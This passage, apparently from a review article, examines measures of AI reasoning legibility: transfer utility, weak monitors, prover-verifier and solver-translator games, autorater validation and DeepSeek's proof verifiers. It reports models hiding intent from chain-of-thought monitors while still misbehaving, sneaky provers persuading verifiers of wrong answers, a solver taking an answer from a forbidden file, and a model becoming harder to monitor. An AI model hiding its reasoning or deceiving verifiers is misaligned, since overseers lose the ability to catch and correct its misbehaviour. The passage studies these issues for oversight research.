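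Jose accepted that the rerun undermined some of the paper's conclusions, and mentioned separate feedback that the grader had inflated the scores of text that was legible but hard to follow. The rerun covered only DeepSeek-R1, so nobody has shown whether the other models' results depend on the host.

GPT-4o detected a real difference between the two sets of texts. The mistake was to attribute it to how DeepSeek had trained the model. Any automated measure of clarity can lead to this mistake, because it scores any text it receives, including text from a badly configured copy of the model. Checking that the copy achieves its expected accuracy would guard against much of this.

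### Letting a weak model finish the reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues measure how well a weaker model can solve a problem after reading part of a stronger model's reasoning. They use this measure, transfer utility, instead of asking a model for its opinion of a text.

The test takes a chain of thought that led to a correct answer and cuts it after three sentences, six, nine and so on. For each cut, a weak model receives the problem and the opening of the reasoning, as if it had written that opening. It continues for up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a program grades its answer. The weak models are Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion). On their own, they solve only about a fifth of the maths problems.

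First-order transfer utility (FOTU) is the weak models' average accuracy over all the cuts:

FOTU(T) = (1/|X|) Σ μ_T(x), summed over every x in X

T is the strong model, and X is the set of percentages from 2 to 100, in steps of 2. μ_T(x) is the weak models' average accuracy after reading the first x percent of the reasoning.

Suppose there were only four lengths: a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning. If accuracy at these lengths is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, FOTU is 50 percent. If accuracy is 20 percent at the first three lengths and 80 percent at the last, FOTU is 35 percent. The complete reasoning is equally useful in both cases, but in the second, most of it doesn't help the weak model.

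A second score, second-order transfer utility (SOTU), measures how evenly the help is spread:

SOTU(T) = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log |X|

Here h(x) is the share of chains of thought for which the weak model first answers correctly at length x, excluding those for which it never does. Like FOTU, SOTU is averaged over the weak models. In the example, if the weak model keeps answering correctly once it has started to, SOTU is 100 percent in the first case and 41 percent in the second. SOTU is meant to penalize reasoning that gives away the answer at the start or withholds the crucial step until the end.

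Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on 7,033 problems in competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Accuracy and FOTU had a rank correlation of −0.39, so more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped weak models less. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 percent, but ranked 11th for FOTU. OpenReasoning-32B was 58 percent accurate and ranked second for FOTU.

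The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70 percent, came first and third for FOTU. The published confidence interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, is misleadingly narrow because it comes from resampling the chains of thought while keeping the same 12 models. The correlation is calculated from 36 combinations of model and dataset. Treating these as independent would give an interval of roughly −0.64 to −0.07, which is still too narrow because each model appears three times.

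Part of the correlation could be an artefact of the set-up, because Roytburg and colleagues stopped every model at 8,192 tokens. Long reasoning tends to have a high FOTU (correlation 0.68) and is also the most likely to hit the limit before reaching an answer. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on the science questions and got only 29 percent right. Adjusting statistically for length barely changed the correlation with accuracy, but the adjustment could only use lengths capped by the limit.

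It is also unclear whether every model's FOTU comes from the same problems. According to the description of the set-up, the test covered only problems that all the strong models had solved, but the formula averages over each model's own correct reasoning. If the formula is accurate, a less accurate model would be measured on easier problems, which weak models are also more likely to solve. FOTU and accuracy could then be negatively correlated even if every model wrote equally clearly.

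A weak model can also copy an answer that the reasoning has already stated, which affects some models' rankings more than others. The answer typically appeared almost 90 percent of the way through the reasoning, but in 10 to 16 percent of cases it appeared before the halfway point. After Roytburg and colleagues removed the openings that contained the answer, the overall ranking stayed similar, but Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in maths and from second to ninth in science. DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three on all three datasets, and GPT-OSS-120B stayed near the bottom in maths and science. The ranking also changed little when they used other weak models, including one with seven billion parameters.

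### Can weak models check this reasoning?

A model that can continue an argument may still be unable to find a mistake in it, so Roytburg and colleagues gave complete chains of thought to small models, called monitors, and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some chains contained natural errors and came from problems that most of the strong models had failed. Others contained injected errors, which Gemini 2.5 Pro made by inserting a subtle mistake into correct reasoning so that the final answer changed.

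The table shows how FOTU correlated with the performance of a small Phi monitor across 11 strong models. Recall is the share of incorrect chains of thought that the monitor caught, and precision is the share of its objections that were justified. The last column combines the two into an F1 score and adjusts for length.

| Problems and errors | Recall | Precision | F1, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
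| Maths, injected | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Maths, natural | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Logic, injected | −0.32 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Logic, natural | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Science, injected | −0.36 | 0.77 | −0.17 |
| Science, natural | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.44 |

In maths, the monitor did better on reasoning from models with a high FOTU. Outside maths, its performance was linked mostly to precision, or the link disappeared after adjusting for length. With 11 models, only the first value in the last column is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

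All the monitors performed close to chance on the science questions, probably because they lacked the necessary facts. Clear reasoning cannot give a reader the means to check a boiling point or a reaction rate. Roytburg and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. This is an important limit on legibility in general, because a person reviewing work in an unfamiliar field is in a similar position.

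The maths results vary more than the paper's main text suggests. With injected errors, the seven-billion-parameter monitor also did better on reasoning with a high FOTU, but the smallest monitor caught fewer errors when FOTU was high (a correlation of −0.75). The smallest monitor performed worse than guessing overall, so its result may mean little. With natural errors, the larger monitor's recall was almost unrelated to FOTU.

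The gap between two of the strong models depends on the kind of error. In maths, the Phi monitor caught 81 percent of DeepSeek-R1's natural errors but only 35 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's. On errors that Gemini injected into solutions to a shared set of problems, the rates were much closer, at 83 and 77 percent. Perhaps GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning is harder to check, or perhaps more accurate models make subtler mistakes. On the logic puzzles, the same monitor caught 91 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's natural errors, despite the model's mediocre FOTU.

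The evidence for transfer utility is weakest on recall, which matters most for human oversight. Roytburg and colleagues say they found a correlation and have not shown that raising a model's transfer utility would make its reasoning easier to verify.

They also tested whether existing reward models already give higher scores to reasoning that helps weak models. On the 1,761 problems that all 12 strong models solved, the correlation between a chain of thought's reward and its FOTU was between −0.09 and 0.02. A reward model that scores each step did no better than two that score the whole text. Training against these reward models would therefore do little to make a strong model's reasoning more helpful to weak models. One reward model tended to give higher scores to models with a high SOTU (a correlation of 0.44), but SOTU is so closely tied to brevity that it may just be scoring shorter reasoning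 higher.

### The same models on different measures

Only a few models appear in more than one of these studies, and their versions may differ. For example, some of the transfer-utility results label DeepSeek-R1 as "R1-0528", a later release.

| Model | Autorater, legibility | Autorater, coverage | Jose's grader | FOTU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% | 4.30, or 2.28 with another host | 3rd of 12 |
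| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% | Not tested | 11th of 12 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% | Sometimes illegible | Not tested |
| QwQ-32B | Not tested | Not tested | Sometimes illegible | 4th of 12 |

DeepSeek-R1 looks almost perfectly legible by one measure and often illegible by another. The faulty host explains most of the disagreement, since GPT-4o rated almost nothing from the Novita copy as seriously illegible. The choice of texts would explain some of it even without the fault. Emmons and colleagues rated only correct answers, while Jose graded all of them, and most of the worst gibberish came before wrong answers. A model could write incoherently whenever it fails and still score 99 percent with the autorater. A person deciding whether to trust an answer doesn't know in advance whether it is correct.

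Brevity could explain the difference for GPT-OSS-120B without any fault of this sort. It averaged 581 tokens on the maths problems, against 3,456 for DeepSeek-R1. Each sentence may be easy to read, so the autorater gives full marks for legibility. But a model with one billion parameters has to work out any missing steps, and often it can't. The coverage score should have reflected these gaps, and the autorater did object that some of the reasoning omitted the derivation. GPT-OSS-120B still averaged 96.7 percent for coverage, presumably because the missing steps were trivial for Gemini.

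Transfer utility has the opposite weakness: it can be high for text that a person would hate to read. Repeating a result five times, for example, would bore a person but may help a weak model. DeepSeek-R1 ranks third for FOTU, although people in the study by Bhambri and colleagues found its raw reasoning hard to follow.

A high autorater score is therefore evidence that a capable reader can follow the text, and a low grade from Jose's grader is evidence that the text has not degenerated into nonsense. FOTU comes closer to measuring how much work the text saves a limited reader. Transfer utility is arguably closest to OpenAI's idea of legibility, because it depends on what a weak reader can do with the text. But it normally uses correct reasoning, so it doesn't test whether a mistake would fool the reader, and Roytburg and colleagues had no human readers to compare with their weak models.

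### When a model may stand in for a person

Developers usually justify an autorater by showing that it agrees with people. The percentage of agreement means little without knowing how often people agree with each other. An autorater that agrees with human raters 68 percent of the time is nearly as good as another person if the raters agree with each other 70 percent of the time, but poor if they agree 99 percent of the time.

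Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, note that autoraters vary so much in quality that researchers need statistical procedures before replacing human raters with them. They cite Calderon and colleagues (2025), who proposed the alternative annotator test. The test leaves out one human rater at a time and compares how well the model and the omitted rater each match the remaining raters. If the model does at least as well as the omitted rater in most cases, replacing a human rater with it is reasonable. None of the three measures of clarity has gone through such a test.

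A recent success with another autorater shows what the test would have to include. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind benchmark in which AI agents produce professional documents such as spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. Three experts and an autorater based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna marked criteria as passed or failed on one document for each of 50 tasks. The autorater agreed with the experts 96.2 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent agreement among the experts.

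Agreement by chance would have been about 57.6 percent, because most criteria were passed. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement: (96.2 − 57.6) / (100 − 57.6) = 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The autorater passed 7.1 percent of the criteria that the experts had failed, but failed only 2.1 percent of those they had passed. The first rate matters more than overall agreement to someone using the autorater to catch mistakes.

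Even if 96.2 percent is good enough for this benchmark, it is very weak evidence that a model can rate clarity. Singh and colleagues attribute the experts' near-unanimity to the objective criteria, which specify things like a computed value, a tolerance or a required field. Each criterion states what the document should contain, so the autorater in effect has an answer key and doesn't see the files the agent worked from. A rubric for clarity cannot include an answer key, since whether a paragraph is easy to follow depends on the reader. The study also concentrated on the more important criteria, and they caution that the result may not apply to minor formatting checks.

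Essay marking is a closer comparison. Huynh and colleagues compared how human markers and autoraters ranked essays, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o's τ with the human scores was 0.46 for sentence fluency and 0.50 for organization. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.46 means that GPT-4o and the human markers put about 73 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 96.2 percent, but they suggest much more disagreement.

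The wording of the rubric also mattered. Adding context and three example essays, and scoring each quality separately, raised GPT-4o's τ for fluency to 0.55. A similar change lowered the τ of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B from 0.56 to 0.52. A rubric validated with one model therefore may not work with another, which is a problem for a prompt meant for any capable model. Model judges can also be sensitive to a text's length, its position in the prompt and the formatting of the instructions, which have little to do with clarity. Huynh and colleagues also found that autoraters agreed better with people when the people agreed with each other, which suggests that clarity is among the harder qualities to automate.

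A validation study for clarity would need several readers from the text's intended audience, since experts and novices may disagree for good reasons. It should measure how accurately they judge solutions rather than how clear they find them, because readers can give confident prose higher clarity ratings. The autorater would then have to predict that accuracy for each text, and its own clarity ratings would matter only as far as they improved the prediction.

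Passing such a test would justify using the autorater on similar texts, but not as a training reward. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their scores, which a model could learn to exploit. Roytburg and colleagues are more hopeful about transfer utility. They suggest adding a reward for legibility or using SOTU to detect cheating in prover-verifier games, but have tried neither. An autorater that agrees with people on ordinary text may not agree with them on text that a model has optimized to score well, so developers who train on the score would have to check it against human readers again afterwards.

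## The accuracy cost, and separating solving from explaining

Training a model to satisfy a small verifier or an autorater can make it worse at finding the correct answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax, a term from a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, one of their co-authors. The tax is the gap in accuracy between a model trained only to be correct and one trained to be checkable as well.

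In the 2024 experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy improved about half as much as that of the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 percent and the other model's at 80 percent, so the tax is 20 points. If both descriptions are right, the starting model solved about 40 percent of the problems.

An accuracy loss of that size doubles the number of wrong answers, from 20 in every 100 to 40. Suppose hurried readers accept half of the correctness-only model's wrong answers, or 10 in every 100 solutions. Readers of the helpful prover's solutions would have to accept no more than a quarter of its wrong answers to let through as few mistakes, and they would still have fewer right answers to use. The 2024 human study reported only overall accuracy, so it can't show whether readers' acceptance of wrong answers fell that far.

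### Why one text may do both jobs badly

A language model works out its answer partly by writing, and the text that helps it may include a first guess, a second method to test the guess, and a revised answer. The correctness-only model solved each problem several times, which may have helped it but was tedious for readers, who need only the argument that worked to check the answer.

In OpenAI's game, the prover writes a single text and the verifier scores all of it. A prover that learns to write a tidy argument from the first line has to commit to an approach before testing whether it works. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they acknowledge that making the chain of thought legible may have limited the prover's accuracy, and that their estimate of the trade-off may therefore be "overly pessimistic".

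The training procedure may also have raised the legibility tax. The helpful prover shared its weights with the sneaky prover, lost reward for correct but unconvincing solutions, and had to improve at maths from scratch in every round. Another procedure might avoid all three problems, so the 20-point gap may be due more to this method than to legibility itself.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested dividing the work between two models. One would use whatever chain of thought made it most accurate, and the other would turn the result into a justification people could follow. Kim and Lee built a version of this in February 2026.

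### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must get the verifier to accept whatever answer the solver gave, and in its sneaky role, a wrong answer. The sneaky translator is also given the correct answer, because otherwise it would have to solve the problem to work out which answer to avoid.

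Let w be the solver's solution, t the faithful translation and t′ the sneaky one. The indicator f(w, t) is 1 if t ends in the same answer as w, and 0 otherwise. With c, v and r as in the original game, the translator's utility is

R_T = ½ E[r(v(x, t), f(w, t))] + ½ E[r(v(x, t′), 1 − c(x, t′))]

This game rewards the faithful translator for agreeing with the solver, whereas the helpful prover in the original game was rewarded for being right. Kim and Lee therefore use the conditional form of completeness, so that the solver's mistakes don't lower the translator's checkability.

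They prove that the verifier and both translators form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the game is complete in the conditional sense, and the game is sound against every possible text.

Most of the proof follows the original, but it adds the case where the solver is wrong. Both translators then argue for wrong answers. A sound verifier gives every text with a wrong answer a score of 0, so neither translator can gain by rewording its argument. Switching to the correct answer would break either translator's role and earn it less. At an equilibrium, a faithful translator never changes the solver's answer, because it could always earn more by changing it back.

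Kim and Lee tested the method with small models that were already old. The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and the verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B. They trained the models over eight rounds on 16,000 grade-school maths problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models. For comparison, they trained a single prover with a method close to OpenAI's. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems and how much of the solver's gain over the base model each system kept.

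| System | Accuracy | Share of the solver's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% | 0% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% | 100% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% | Over 99% |
| Single prover, older method | 22.3% | 27% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, changing about two answers in the whole test. This is easy to achieve because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A program that copied the answer and wrote nothing else would have had no legibility tax either. The result matters only if the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that they did not run a human study to test this.

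Their published samples are not entirely reassuring. In one problem, people borrowed 42 library books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. The untrained translator keeps both steps in a wordy rewrite. By round 8, the faithful translator is much briefer, but it omits the addition. It gives 42 for yesterday, calculates 126 for today and then states the answer as 168.

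The sneaky translator's sample from the same round contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The two texts differ mainly in their last line, and the false one arguably reads better because its answer is the result of its last step. To tell which is correct, a reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the missing sum. This is only one easy problem, but it shows that a shorter translation can omit the step a reader most needs.

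### How good the comparison is

The single prover's 22.3 percent may exaggerate the legibility tax. That prover kept 27 percent of the gain from correctness-only training, while OpenAI's kept about half. Kim and Lee changed the models, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the verifier's loss and the prompts. They also rescaled the verifier's scores and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, because training was otherwise too slow. They stopped this comparison in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores.

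Kim and Lee have a more basic doubt about the baseline. They say another main cause of the tax could have been the single prover's lack of a separate chain of thought. The prover had to begin its proof immediately, whereas the solver in the new system could write up to 2,048 tokens before the translator began.

A fairer comparison would let a single prover reason in a private scratchpad and then write a proof, with the verifier seeing only the proof. If this prover were as accurate as the solver, a second model would be unnecessary. Another useful comparison would start the single prover from the trained solver's weights. In the experiment, the prover began every round as a model that solved fewer than one problem in ten, and had to learn maths and clear writing together. Without these comparisons, the results are good evidence that a translator can preserve a solver's accuracy, but not that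 separating the two jobs explains the whole gap of almost 35 points.

### Right answers for bad reasons

Kim and Lee prompt the translator to keep the solver's reasoning as well as its answer, but the reward checks only the answer, so the translator can replace the reasoning and still count as faithful.

Suppose the solver makes two errors on the library problem. It writes 3 × 42 = 136 and then 136 + 42 = 168, and the errors cancel out. The translator writes 3 × 42 = 126 and 126 + 42 = 168. The translator's answer matches the solver's, so the translation counts as faithful, and a verifier should score it as more convincing than a copy of the bad arithmetic.

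This is an improvement for someone who wants to know how many books people borrowed, because the translated argument is valid regardless of where the answer came from. But it would mislead someone deciding whether to trust the solver with the next problem, because the translator has removed the evidence that the solver cannot multiply reliably.

The same would happen if the solver had found 168 in an answer file it was not supposed to open. The translator could supply a valid derivation, and the reader would never learn about the file. The omission would be more serious for judgments that no short argument can settle, such as whether to give someone a loan. A solver might reject an applicant because of their postcode, and a translator might justify the rejection by citing the applicant's income. The reader could confirm every figure and still not know why the applicant was rejected.

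These examples assume that the translator can find a good argument. On a harder problem, it might have only the solver's correct answer and a chain of thought that it cannot follow. It would then do best to write whatever the verifier accepts. Since the program labels solutions by their final answers, it would label a bogus proof as correct if it reached the right answer, and the next verifier would learn to accept such proofs.

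### When the solver is wrong

The trained solver failed on 43 percent of the test problems. In those cases, a faithful translator must present a wrong answer, so its task is almost the same as the sneaky translator's. If the solver stops at 126 on the library problem, as the untrained solver did, a faithful translation must also end in 126, and the theorem relies on the verifier to reject that translation.

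No verifier is perfectly sound, and Kim and Lee's training reward includes a partial safeguard. The translator writes four versions of each solver solution in one role, and a program rescales the verifier's scores for them to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A version earns −2 if its answer doesn't suit the role or its rescaled score is zero or below. Otherwise, it earns its rescaled score. But if the faithful translator presents a wrong answer, the sign is reversed, so a high score becomes a penalty.

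The table works through four faithful versions with relative scores of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4.

| Relative score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.4 | −2 | −2 |

The training algorithm compares each version's reward with the average of the other three. When the solver is wrong, the most convincing version earns exactly that average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The version that scored 0.2 does best, and training discourages the two least convincing ones. With four versions, a relative score cannot exceed about 1.7, so any above-average version earns more than −2. The reversed sign therefore weakens the incentive to argue well for a wrong answer but doesn't remove it.

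The translator also receives a reward of −2 if it corrects the solver's mistake. A reader would be better off with a translator that could report finding no sound argument for the solver's answer, but this reward does not encourage that. After training, the faithful translator has no answer key, so it can be less convincing about wrong answers only if it can detect them.

Kim and Lee report the average verifier scores during training and the accuracy of the final answers, but neither is enough to determine the risk to readers. They could have measured that risk by counting how often the verifier accepted faithful translations of wrong answers.

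### Leaving the chain of thought alone

Separating the two texts could also help with monitoring. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any pressure on the chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing models for "bad thoughts" made them hide their intent without stopping most of their misbehaviour.

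If the final text is for readers, developers can leave the chain of thought for monitors. In the answer-file example, the user would check the derivation of 168, and a monitor could detect from the chain of thought that the solver had opened the file. This might work because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and affects the chain of thought only indirectly, much as it affects the model's internal activations. The chain of thought may therefore contain things the model would lose reward for showing in its output, such as an intent to misbehave.

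A chain of thought that nobody grades can still become hard to read, as happened with the correctness-only model. A translator could then give users a clear proof, but a monitor would still have to make sense of the original chain of thought.

Grading only the output may not leave the chain of thought unchanged either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, identifies two ways in which it can teach a model to hide bad behaviour, even if the grader never sees the chain of thought:

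- A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and make its chain of thought look safe too.
- The model writes its output after its chain of thought and is influenced by it. If safe-looking thoughts make a safe output more likely, rewarding the output also reinforces those thoughts.

The study offers a mitigation for each and reports that these mitigations improved the combination of monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. It concludes that keeping chains of thought monitorable is harder than researchers had believed.

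Both effects could occur in a single model that writes a private scratchpad and then a public proof, because the same weights produce both texts. Kim and Lee's arrangement should avoid them while the translator is training, because the solver's weights are frozen. This advantage would disappear if a developer trained the two models together or rewarded the solver for writing solutions that are easy to translate. Freezing the solver also doesn't remove the effects of pressure from its earlier training. In Kim and Lee's experiment, that training rewarded only correct answers, but developers of commercial models also reward safe and polite ones.

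Developers have begun to treat this separation as a rule. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

OpenAI's own 2024 method would break this rule if a developer applied it unchanged to a current reasoning model, because the verifier is an automated grader that scores the prover's chain of thought. To comply, the developer would have to show the verifier only a separate final text. The translator would then be one way to meet a safety requirement as well as to reduce the tax.

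The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization outside OpenAI, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence on whether this had damaged monitorability.

Monitorability can also decline for less clear reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. The overview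 does not attribute the decline in monitorability to output training, so it doesn't confirm the mechanisms in the ICLR study.

The decline still weakens the case for relying on a chain of thought to reveal what a polished explanation leaves out. A proof would still be valid, but a monitor might no longer discover that the solver had taken the answer from a file. OpenAI says the findings underline the need for ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

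## Where the verifier's standard of correctness comes from

OpenAI's game and Kim and Lee's version of it both need an answer key to train the verifier, reward the prover and tell whether an attack on the verifier has succeeded, though neither uses clarity ratings. If the key is wrong, the verifier learns to accept mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that some labels on their ChatGPT-generated problems may be incorrect, although they found no significant effect on the verifiers' accuracy in a preliminary analysis.

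### Beyond the answer key

An answer key for grade-school maths is cheap to make. According to Kirchner and colleagues, their method would work in any field with a finite set of possible final answers, but is less relevant where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. For example, nobody has an answer key for an unproved theorem or for the effects of a law that has not yet passed.

For such cases, Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on problems with known answers and hoping that the skill carries over. A verifier that has learned to give low scores to unexplained numbers in arithmetic problems might also do so in a company's accounts. They expect that training on many fields would help, but they could not test this because they had only one dataset.

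Researchers can test whether a verifier generalizes from easy problems to harder ones by training it on easy problems, having it judge harder ones, and scoring its judgments against labels they withheld from training. They can only do this with problems that someone has already solved, which excludes the problems for which people would most want a verifier.

A related experiment in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy a model loses when its training labels come from a weaker model instead of an answer key. Four small models of one to three billion parameters were the supervisors, and three larger models of seven to nine billion were the students. Each supervisor learned a task from labelled examples, then labelled new examples for the student. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 pairs of models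 and 15 language tasks.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Small supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

The supervisor's labels gave the student about two thirds of the improvement that true labels would have given. Of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels got 71.9 percent right, so it did not simply copy its supervisor.

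This result is encouraging for anyone who has only imperfect labels. But the supervisors, though smaller than the students, were more accurate at the start, and the students faced the same kind of task in training and testing. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a verifier that has mastered easy problems can judge hard ones. The supervisors themselves also still learned from labelled examples.

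### Teaching a model to grade proofs

Many important problems in mathematics require a proof and have no final number to compare with an answer key. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed training a model on proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Research problems are harder still, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that without expert review, it is difficult to establish whether such proofs are correct.

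In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

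The verifier learned from these scores. It reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, then lists any issues it finds and gives a score. If it follows the required format, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

The experts' scores cover more than correctness, because a proof loses half a point for leaving out details. In OpenAI's experiment, the pressure to explain each step could come only from the verifier's weakness. Here some of it comes from a rubric that people wrote and applied, so the training data again includes human judgments of clarity, counted as part of the correctness score.

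Shao and colleagues noticed a flaw in the reward. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because it assumes what it is supposed to prove. If a verifier overlooks this but also gives the proof 0 because it reports an algebra mistake that isn't there, it still earns the full reward. Over many proofs, the verifier could learn to guess scores well and make up the reasons.

DeepSeek therefore added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's criticisms. Experts rated some of the verifier's analyses on whether the issues it raised were real and justified the score it gave, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. DeepSeek then retrained the verifier, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that inventing mistakes lowered the reward.

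The average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it, so they would probably have risen somewhat even if the criticisms had not become more truthful. New expert ratings of the analyses would have been better evidence.

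The prover, which Shao and colleagues call the proof generator, trains against the verifier's score. At first it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. DeepSeek therefore made the prover write an assessment of each proof and rewarded it for honesty as well as success:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (agreement with the verifier's score) × (quality of the self-assessment)

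Agreement is again 1 minus the difference between the two scores, and the quality rating comes from meta-verification. The table shows the reward when every quality rating is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that fails completely still earns some reward for admitting it, an option Kim and Lee's translator didn't have when the solver was wrong. But the reward depends on the verifier's judgment, so a prover that correctly reports a flaw the verifier missed would lose reward for disagreeing.

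### Replacing the expert graders

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek first had the verifier analyse each proof several times and show the experts possible problems. The experts then mostly had to decide whether a stated problem was real, which is easier than finding one. The meta-verifier does the same check, so DeepSeek used it to automate this step.

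In the automated procedure, the verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof. If an analysis reports an issue, the meta-verifier assesses the criticism several times, and the majority of those assessments determines whether it is valid. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If no criticism is found valid, the label is 1. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or discarded.

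In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automated labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give no figures for the agreement. The most important missing figure is how often the procedure labelled a flawed proof as correct.

A proof gets the top label when none of the verifier's analyses finds a flaw in it. This is reasonable if each analysis has an independent chance of catching any given flaw. If that chance is 10 percent, 64 analyses will all miss the flaw only about once in 850 cases. But if the verifier always detects one flaw in ten and never detects the other nine, its average detection rate is still 10 percent, yet 64 analyses will miss 90 percent of the flaws. Proofs whose flaws are all missed then enter the next round of training as examples of correct proofs.

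Human grading provides the best evidence that this did not go badly wrong. For the hardest problems, the final model wrote many proofs, checked each 64 times and kept improving the best ones. Experts graded its highest-scoring proofs for three competitions from 2024 and 2025, and gave full marks on 20 of the 24 problems, including five of the six from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates, the model scored 118 out of 120. The highest human score was 90.

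In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, every proof that experts accepted in full had also passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and when a proof fell short, the model had usually identified the real problem. This compares model grading directly with expert grading, but it covers few problems and only the proofs the model scored highest. It also does not show how often the model passed proofs that experts would fail. Other results in the paper, including a comparison on 91 problems in which DeepSeek's model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are weaker evidence because the verifier was the only grader.

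DeepSeek's success also complicates OpenAI's finding that a verifier should be much smaller than the prover. DeepSeek's prover starts each round from the verifier's weights, and the final model serves as both prover and verifier. The verifier reasons at length before giving a score and learned from experts what a gap in a proof looks like, which may make up for it not being weaker than the prover. Shao and colleagues measured how good the proofs were, not how quickly or accurately readers could judge them, so their results don't show whether people find the proofs easier to check.

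### Fixed programs as verifiers

For some problems, the verifier can be an ordinary program instead of a trained model. Suppose a model outputs 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, along with the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. A program confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger. The program needs no answer key and cannot accept a wrong answer from any model.

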